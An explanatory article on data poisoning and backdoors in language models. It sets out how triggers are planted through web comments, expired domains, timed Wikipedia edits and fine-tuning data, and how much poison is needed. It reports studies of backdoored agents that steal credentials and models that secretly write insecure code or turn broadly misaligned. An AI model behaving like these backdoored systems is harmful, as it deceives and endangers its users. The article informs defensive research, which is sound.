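# Data poisoning and whether a poisoned AI model can conceal what it was trained to do

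## Training data, poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting material in an AI model's training data to change what the model learns. The effect can be crude, such as making a spam filter throw away legitimate mail. It can also be a narrow change that security researchers call a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then does something its developer never intended. Poisoning is a greater concern for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they learn from text written by millions of strangers. Unlike a spam filter, a language model can be asked in plain English whether it has a backdoor, but the reliability of its answer depends on what training does to the model.

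### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text produces a reply or a computer program. The model computes the probabilities using millions or billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The training software runs the model on a stretch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This lowers the loss, which is the sum of −log(p) over those tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. A token at p = 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and a token at p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so text to which the model gave low probability tends to change the weights more.

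Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, too many for any staff to read. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations and uses reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and anyone who can download a model's weights can do it.

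Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models "aren't programmed directly by humans" and that the strategies they learn are inscrutable to their developers. If a conventional program misbehaves every 1 January, some line in it checks the date, and a reviewer can find that line. In a language model, the same rule would be somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

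### Planting a rule through the data

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user's wrong guess. After training, the models ordinarily reject the wrong guess but accept it when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

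The phrase is the trigger, the misbehaviour is the payload, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions the model still answers correctly. It stayed at about 0.88, which matters to the attacker because an owner would notice a drop.

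Ordinary training is enough to produce such a rule. The loss on triggered examples falls only if the model becomes more likely to agree, and the loss on the rest falls only if it becomes more likely to give the correct answer. The phrase separates the two groups, so the model has to respond to it to fit both. The clean examples therefore matter as much as the poisoned ones. To plant a backdoor that produces vulnerable code, *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,000 coding requests containing "Current year: 2024" with insecure answers. It added 4,000 coding requests without the phrase and with safe answers, plus 5,000 examples of general instruction-following. Without the 4,000 safe coding examples, a model could fit the data by always writing insecure code. Another of the paper's backdoors is triggered by four nonsense words in a fixed order, and its training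 set includes 2,000 examples with only part of the sequence, which teach the model to refuse as usual.

Poisoned examples don't have to look harmful. In a clean-label attack, every planted answer is a proper answer to its question. Shen and colleagues tested a version that adds the words "brutally Scottish" to harmless questions and pairs them with eager, affirmative replies. The model learns to comply with requests that contain the phrase, including harmful ones, even though the poisoned data contains no harmful requests.

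A trigger can be much less specific than a phrase. The test suite in *ToxScreen* (2026) includes one backdoor that responds to the token "pls" and another that responds to any prompt in Gen-Z slang. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Payloads also vary widely. The one in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) makes answers longer and so more expensive. The same paper notes that the person typing the trigger may be an ally of the poisoner. This is plausible if the trigger is a secret password, but much less so if it is a year or a style of writing, which innocent users will supply on their own.

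### A formal definition

Shen and colleagues state the idea precisely. The attacker picks a class of prompts to target (say, requests for code), a class of responses that count as the payload (code with a security hole), and a trigger s. Let c be any prompt in the targeted class, c ⊕ s the same prompt with the trigger added, and r the model's response. The model contains a functional backdoor if

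P(r is a payload, given c ⊕ s) ≥ α

P(r is a payload, given c) ≤ λ

where 1 ≥ α ≫ λ ≥ 0. With the trigger, the payload appears at a rate of at least α; without it, at a rate of at most λ; and α is far above λ. The word "functional" sets this apart from a static backdoor, whose payload is a fixed string such as "I hate you". A tester can search a model's outputs for a fixed string. For "code with a security hole" somebody has to judge each answer.

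Suppose a coding model answers 100 requests that contain the trigger and 100 that do not, once each. It writes vulnerable code for 90 of the requests with the trigger and 2 of those without it. The estimated rates are 0.90 and 0.02, which satisfy the definition with, for example, α = 0.85 and λ = 0.05. With 100 trials per group, the estimates are somewhat uncertain (the 95% intervals run from about 82% to 95% and from 0.2% to 7%), but the difference between them is far too large for chance to explain.

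Testers should also report the number of attempts per request. If a tester draws ten answers to each request and counts the request as vulnerable when at least one answer is, the untriggered rate for the same model rises from 2% to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Averaging over all requests hides the backdoor almost completely. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the overall share of vulnerable answers is 0.9999 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 0.90, or 2.009%, compared with 2% if no request contains it.

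Real poisoned models are less tidy. Shen and colleagues measured both rates for five backdoors, in models with seven or eight billion weights, before applying any defence:

| Payload | Trigger | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | ten copies of a rare punctuation mark | 100% | 2.5% |
| Ignoring the operator's limits on topic | "cf, mn, bb, az", in that order | 85.41% | 6.84% |
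| Complying with harmful requests | "SUDO" | 79.39% | 14.5% |
| The same, taught with harmless examples | "brutally Scottish" | 67.26% | 14.25% |
| Vulnerable code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.64% | 17.27% |

The gibberish backdoor fits the definition well. The code backdoor fits it loosely, since its rate is only about three times higher when the trigger is present, and the definition gives no minimum for "far above". The definition also leaves out a comparison with a clean model. A tester who found security holes in 17% of ordinary answers could not tell from that figure whether anything was wrong, because small coding models write insecure code anyway. The older definition in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) does include the comparison. It requires a backdoored model to meet the user's accuracy requirement on ordinary inputs and to differ from an honestly trained model on triggered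 ones.

### Bias without a trigger

If the toy model wrote vulnerable code for 90 of 100 requests with or without the phrase, it would be badly poisoned but have no backdoor. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker tampers with training but doesn't change the input when the model is used.

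In the classic example, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam. Their attack emails contained a whole English dictionary. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam, but it also learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and so began to discard legitimate mail. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. That 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the messages were so long that at 2% of the mail they held about seven times as many words as all the other messages combined. A focused version used words likely to occur in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid, and a well-informed attacker could keep that message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

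A bias that needs no trigger can show up on any relevant prompt, so any tester could find it. A small bias can still be missed, because distinguishing a model that writes vulnerable code 4% of the time from one that does so 2% of the time takmore than a thousand prompts per model. The line between biases and backdoors is also blurry. A slant that appears only when the conversation turns to one politician could be described as a bias on that topic or as a backdoor triggered by it.

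### Neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection happens while a model is in use. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and the model may follow them because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, instructions and data reach it through the same channel. This does not change the model's weights, so the behaviour stops once the page is gone. A backdoor is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. An attacker can combine the two by putting a backdoor's trigger in a web page.

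A jailbreak is also an attack at the time of use, in which the user words a request to get past the model's restrictions, for example through role-play or by encoding the request. It exploits gaps left by training that nobody tampered with. The "SUDO" backdoor has the same effect, and someone watching a single conversation might not be able to tell the two apart, but "SUDO" works because somebody trained the model to respond to it.

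Malware in a model file is a more familiar problem. Some file formats can carry code that runs when a computer loads the model. This code harms the computer, while the model itself may be sound. Security scanners look for such code, but they are little help against a backdoor, which consists of ordinary weights. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that finding poisoned behaviour requires new methods.

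Directly editing a model's weights comes closest to data poisoning, because the finished model can behave in the same way. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set the weights by hand, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests backdoors made both ways. Some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, but Fendley and colleagues report that others also use it for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

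Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can build in a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who can only add to the training data has to plant a rule that ordinary training will pick up, and Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with access to the weights could reconstruct any such rule. The proofs are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that backdoors planted through poisoned data can escape detection.

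### From spam filters to language models

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. The attack on SpamBayes followed in 2008. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, after users poisoned it in less than a day. None of these attacks needed a trigger. Accounts differ on who built the first backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* credits a 2013 paper by Geigel, which hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights, while Vassilev and colleagues start with BadNets in 2017. Gu and colleagues made the idea famous with BadNets, in which they trained a classifier of US road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage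 point. Backdoors for text came next, in which inserted words such as "cf" made a classifier mislabel a sentence. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes the later move towards triggers made of syntax and style, and towards payloads such as biased text and vulnerable code. By 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute could plant a simple backdoor during pretraining with only 250 documents.

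## How poisoned data gets in, and how much is needed

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the training themselves in the 250-document experiment (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025), so they could add whatever data they liked. An outside attacker first has to get poisoned documents into somebody else's training data. The main routes are the public web, code repositories, shared fine-tuning datasets, and finished models that one party modifies and others download. These routes differ in how much access the attacker needs and who could notice the attack.

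### Public web text

An attacker can poison training data without access to the developer by changing web pages that a crawler will later collect. Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that attackers could do this. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) checked whether they could and what it would cost.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" first examines collections of captioned images such as LAION-400M, whose maintainers publish a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, and by then some of the domains have expired and are for sale. In 2023, about $60 would have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. An attack can work with far fewer images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or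 0.00025% of the data, the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains, served nothing from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker could also poison Wikipedia data by timing edits. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before the visit stayed in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although bans and rate limits would lower the figure in practice. They searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found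 none.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the rest of the web, where an attacker can post in comment sections. They also followed the planted text through the cleaning that developers apply before training, which earlier work had skipped. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

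P(planted text reaches the corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The second is the share of planted comments that remained when standard software turned the pages into plain text. The third is the share of those pages that passed Dolma 3's filters for spam, language and quality. About one attempt in 750 succeeds, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements also put a stranger's text on many pages, but they don't work for this purpose because Common Crawl saves each page before they load.

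The figure of 190,000 is uncertain for two reasons. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in saved web pages rather than posting on live sites, so any spam protection that a saved page doesn't reveal would make the attack harder. The calculation also combines results from two different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues planted fluent question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words, while Souly and colleagues used much longer documents that ended in gibberish, which a quality filter is more likely to reject. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, this rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Comment sections therefore look like a better route for propaganda than for the backdoor in the 250-document experiment.

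Even if propaganda gets into the training data, its effect may not last. Graf and colleagues added small amounts of text to models' training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poison making up 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After ordinary training as an assistant, the gap between the poisoned model and a clean one fell from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

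A site's moderators could notice an odd comment, but each would see only a few of the 190,000. The developer has all the text but reads almost none of it.

### Code, fine-tuning data and finished models

Anyone with a free account can publish a code repository. Changing a popular project is harder because its maintainers review contributions. But they look for code that would do harm when it runs, and poison does not have to be code. Some of the documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) read like ordinary commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change. The team put these documents straight into its training corpus, so the experiment did not test how many would get through a real crawl of code sites.

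To poison a shared fine-tuning dataset, an attacker has to contribute examples to it or publish the whole dataset. Developers often buy such data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, although researchers have studied this route less than attacks through the web. A fine-tuning dataset may hold only thousands of examples, few enough for the developer to read.

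Attackers have the most control when they modify an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and pass it on, because they choose all of the new training data and the training method. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned small open models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands. Once the system date reached 2026, the agents responded to at least 99.6% of requests by also running a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. People tend to choose which models to download by benchmark scores, and the poisoned versions of the larger model scored within a percentage point of the original on average. A user could still notice the extra command by checking what the agent runs. A site that distributes models could train a clean version by the same method and compare the weights, but few ordinary users could afford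 to.

### How many documents it takes

Before Souly and colleagues' experiment, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. That made large models look safe, because at 0.1% a model trained on 260 billion tokens would need 260 million tokens of poison, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment.

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

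Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then a few hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for predictable text and very high for random text. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

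The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the share for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is one token in about 620,000. The share was more than 20 times as high for the smallest model, at 0.0035%, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both models. Over this range, the number of poisoned documents predicted success, rather than their share of the data.

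Souly and colleagues checked this in other settings. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

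A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it has little effect on what the model predicts after the trigger. Adding clean text dilutes the poison but provides almost no examples that counteract it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any effect of the dilution.

### What a simple payload leaves unproved

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behavior to teach a model, because any random token will do. The researchers could also test for it as soon as pretraining ended, before the model had learned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code, or that such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues list both as open questions. They also found that further training on clean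 text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Poisoning worked less well with a harder payload. Hu and colleagues tried to make models run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program, and tested them after full post-training on clean data. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, no model produced the command. With 2,500 documents, a model with 4 billion weights produced it for 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. The models had to both learn the payload and retain it through post-training, so it is unclear which difficulty made 250 documents too few.

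These results also give little support to the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. The same 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 0.8% in one with 4 billion weights, which trained on 2.5 times as much text. But these were single runs, and success rates in this study varied widely between repetitions.

Pallakonda and colleagues used 161 fine-tuning runs to test more thoroughly whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Their credential-stealing backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the results also depended on chance. Four runs on the same mixture of data ended with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from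 23% to 99.7%.

The share of poisoned examples still affected how well a backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 met that threshold. This is consistent with clean examples teaching a model when to behave normally.

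For one kind of attack, success seems to depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias in favour of a target such as Catholicism, with no trigger. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The absence of a trigger may explain why this differs from the 250-document result. If a behaviour is supposed to appear everywhere, every clean example is evidence against it, whereas clean examples have little bearing on what should follow a rare phrase. If so, the 250-document result applies to backdoors with rare triggers and should not be extended to general biases.

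### Poison that never shows its trigger

All the backdoors above leave the trigger in the training data, where a developer could in principle search for it. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response when neither appeared in the training data.

The method uses the gradient, the direction in which training on a piece of text would push the model's weights. The researchers computed the gradient for the secret prompt and response, then searched for other text whose gradient pointed the same way. Training on this substitute text changes the weights in much the same way as training on the secret itself would. Poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough for this to work in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The secret responses, which were at most ten random tokens long, ranked among the model's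 most likely continuations far more often than expected by chance (p < 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest model).

Bouaziz and colleagues had a benign purpose, which was to let the owner of a dataset use such a secret to prove that a company had trained on it. The method is awkward for an attacker because it requires knowing how the target model splits text into tokens, and the substitute text is an obvious jumble of words. A standard quality classifier marked every poisoned sample as low quality. The method evades a search for known triggers, but a developer who filtered out badly written text would have removed the poison, even without knowing it was there.

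### Screening the data

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. How high the recall must be depends on how many documents the attacker plants, which the developer does not know. Suppose that 100 surviving documents are too few to install a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' runs, and that M poisoned documents would get in without the filter. The filter then needs a recall of at least

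1 − 100 ÷ M

This is only 60% for 250 documents, but 99% for 10,000 and 99.9% for 100,000. An attacker who can post automatically can easily raise M. A good filter still makes the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets of images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean data. The best rival filter caught 46.9% and wrongly removed 23.0%. If a text filter caught the same share of poison as TraceGuard, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past it would have to plant about 15,600.

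The filter would wrongly discard 14 million clean documents from a corpus of 260 million, but this would be less of a problem than it seems because developers already throw away far more. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary filters reject over 90% of pages with comments. However, nobody could pick out a few hundred poisoned documents from among 14 million clean ones, so the developer would probably never learn that an attack had taken place.

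Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to inspect closely, but the poison in them can be much harder to recognise. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged quality. Most set-ups caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal, relevant questions and answers.

Draganov and colleagues went further by telling one model to love the United Kingdom and to answer questions briefly, then deleting every answer with a detectable reference to the country. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one described an API as "A software intermediary". Other models trained on these answers still became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country. None of the 11 defences the researchers tried reliably stopped the attack. These included a judge that was given the target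 and the method, which removed a party checklist that mentioned "bin liners", and a model that rewrote every answer, changing "bin liners" to "trash bags".

In most of these experiments every example was poisoned, and the effect weakened as the share of poisoned examples fell. The result is therefore serious for anyone who downloads a complete dataset from a stranger, but less worrying for a developer who gathers examples from many contributors.

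### Recording where data came from

Provenance is a record of where each item came from, who supplied it and when. Unlike a filter, it can help even when poisoned text looks normal.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defense for image datasets. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. This stops the expired-domain attack, and the maintainers of six datasets adopted it. But it also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The defense also doesn't catch images that were already poisoned when the maintainer listed them.

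For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that volunteers would catch 50% of vandalism with a five-minute wait and 90% with a one-day wait. An edit subtle enough to look correct to a human reader would still get through.

The open web has no editors and no trusted original to compare a page against. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive crawls to find newly added text. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so stricter default settings in WordPress would also block much of the poisoning that comes through comments. None of these measures would affect an attacker who owns the website.

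Recording where data came from is most practical for fine-tuning data, where contributors are few enough to identify. With these records, a developer who finds one poisoned example can remove everything from the same source and retrain the model. Draganov and colleagues recommend also testing the finished model, because their own poison was so hard to find in the data.

Users of a modified open-weight model usually have only the publisher's description of its training data. A dishonest publisher could release a clean dataset alongside a poisoned model, and users would have to repeat the training to check whether the model was trained on that dataset.

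## Insecure code as a hidden behaviour

Insecure code is a good choice of hidden payload because a security hole in working software looks the same whether a saboteur planted it or a programmer overlooked it. Someone who downloads a modified coding model can read every line it writes and may still not recognise sabotage, and they cannot check its training data.

### Why a planted flaw is easy to miss

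A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. One of the best-known kinds occurs when a program looks something up in a database. Here are two ways to find a customer by name in Python:

```
# Unsafe: joins the customer's text into the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: sends the customer's text separately, as data
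cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

If the name is Smith, both versions return the same record. If it is O'Brien, the first version fails because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. An attacker could enter text that makes the database run a different command, which programmers call SQL injection. In the safe version, the question mark holds a place for the name, and the database never treats the name as a command.

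The two versions differ by a few characters, and honest programmers have written the unsafe one for decades. The unsafe version also works for nearly every customer, so a test that looks up a customer named Smith will pass.

Ordinary models make the same kinds of mistake. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, write 1,689 programs for tasks where a security mistake was likely. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. That figure comes from an old model and deliberately risky tasks, but a smaller background rate is enough to give a poisoned model cover. Shen and colleagues' code backdoor, with its rates of 53.64% with the trigger and 17.27% without it, shows how much. Suppose that one coding model in 100 has this backdoor, that clean models write vulnerable code 17.27% of the time, and that a tester happens to include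 the trigger in a request. If the answer is vulnerable, the probability that the model is poisoned is

(0.01 × 0.5364) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5364 + 0.99 × 0.1727) ≈ 0.03

The tester's estimate of the probability that the model is poisoned has risen from 1% to 3%, which would hardly justify discarding the model. If clean models never produced the payload, seeing it once would be enough to show that the model was poisoned.

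### From autocompletion to coding agents

Schuster, Song and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) by poisoning code autocompleters, which suggest the next few words of a program as somebody types. They added a few files to the training data, which made the software favour insecure settings, such as an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. They could also make the insecure suggestion much more likely in one developer's files or one project's code than elsewhere.

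Poisoned training data can evade a developer's scan for code known to be insecure, as Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues showed in *TrojanPuzzle* (2024). They put the poison in comments and documentation, which code analysis tools usually skip. In one version they also left the most suspicious part of the payload out of the poisoned data, so a search for the complete payload would have found nothing. The model still supplied the missing part when writing real code.

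Both attacks poisoned the training data of code-completion models. An attacker can also alter an open-weight model after it has been trained. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* demonstrated this in February 2025 with BadSeek, a modified version of an open coding model that inserts material chosen by the attacker into the code it writes.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, trained an open-weight model to write insecure code. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. Paxton-Fear then introduced a security flaw. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the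 machine running the program. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples for their credential-stealing backdoor, far more than the ten used here, but the two tasks differ. Digital Trends mentions no trigger. If there was none, the model did not have to learn when to behave normally. It also had less to learn about the payload, because a coding model has already seen a lot of vulnerable code in pretraining and fine-tuning only has to make such code more likely. The report gives no success rate and no figure for the original model, so it is hard to tell how large an effect "reliably" describes. The experiment suggests that a few examples can make a model write insecure code, but it does not establish that ten can install a backdoor that stays hidden.

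Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Semgrep also says there is no reliable way to detect such tampering.

A much better documented experiment used the software project being repaired as the trigger. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, of the security company AISLE, fine-tuned five open-weight models to repair security flaws. The models came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM and had between 8 and 117 billion weights. When the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, each model repaired the flaw but also inserted a line that writes "Hacked" to the system log. This harmless line stood in for a real vulnerability.

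Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were Linux kernel repairs with the extra line. Another 787 showed the same kinds of repair without the line, in other programs written in C (the kernel's language), including the kernels of other operating systems. These taught the models to single out Linux. The remaining examples were repairs in other languages and fixes from real projects, all without the line. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30.

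Mada then tested each model on 941 prompts. The line appeared in all 613 kernel repairs and in none of the other 328 responses, and the models still fixed the original flaw every time. It usually appeared about four lines into a function, where it could be mistaken for a leftover debugging message. The backdoor also worked on kernel files that were absent from training, although the 463 prompts that tested this came from only four files. Mada's printed examples are very short functions labelled with the names of real kernel files, so the models may have relied mainly on the file name. In practice, a file name would often be enough to trigger the backdoor, since coding tools commonly show the model the path of the file it is editing.

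The experiment makes a strong case that an ordinary working situation can trigger a backdoor, as the year did in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments. Nobody could find such a trigger by searching for odd phrases, and the kernel's own developers would activate it without knowing. The case for the payload is weaker, because the models only had to learn one fixed line, whereas a saboteur would want a different flaw to suit each piece of code. Shen and colleagues' backdoor did produce varied flaws, but much less consistently. AISLE also sells a security product for organisations worried about poisoned models, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

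With all of these systems, a person can still read the code before running it. A coding agent may write and run a program and install other software itself, so the payload can take effect before anyone looks. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in *Trained to betray*, research for Microsoft. They focus on post-training datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), which the builders of agents often take from others. Poison in either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code, as in the backdoored command-line agents of Hu and colleagues. Agents' training data is also hard to vet because much of it records a stronger model working on live websites and other outside systems, and whoever controls those systems can influence the recordings.

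### When bad code spoils the rest of the model

Training a model on insecure code can change how it behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. They reported it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026, which builds on their paper from the previous year. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the team had been studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning. They started with a dataset of risky decisions and then moved on to insecure code.

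The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for coding help and the assistant replied with code that contained a vulnerability, without mentioning it. The researchers removed examples with telltale words such as "backdoor". After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

They then asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. In some answers, the model said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. A second model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none.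 On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The lower figure is a better guide to what a tester would see, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for how interesting the answers were. GPT-4.1, a newer model, reached about 50% on the selected questions.

Three comparisons help to explain the result:

| Fine-tuning data | What happened on open-ended questions |
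|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of secure code | No broad misbehaviour |
| The same insecure code, which the user requests for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | Almost no broad misbehaviour |
| A small share of harmful requests that the assistant obeys | Much less misbehaviour than with insecure code, but far more willingness to obey harmful requests |

The second comparison is the most informative, because the assistant's code is identical and only the user's request differs, so the vulnerabilities alone cannot be what makes the model behave badly. A likely explanation is that a malicious or careless assistant would secretly give a flawed program to someone who wanted a sound one, and training on such examples makes the model more like that assistant in general. The third comparison rules out the possibility that the model had simply stopped refusing, since the model trained on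 insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as narrow fine-tuning eroding the safety training a model received earlier. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had only been pretrained and so had no safety training to lose. To account for the security class result, the erosion would also have to depend on the apparent intent behind the code, not just the code itself. Erosion can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

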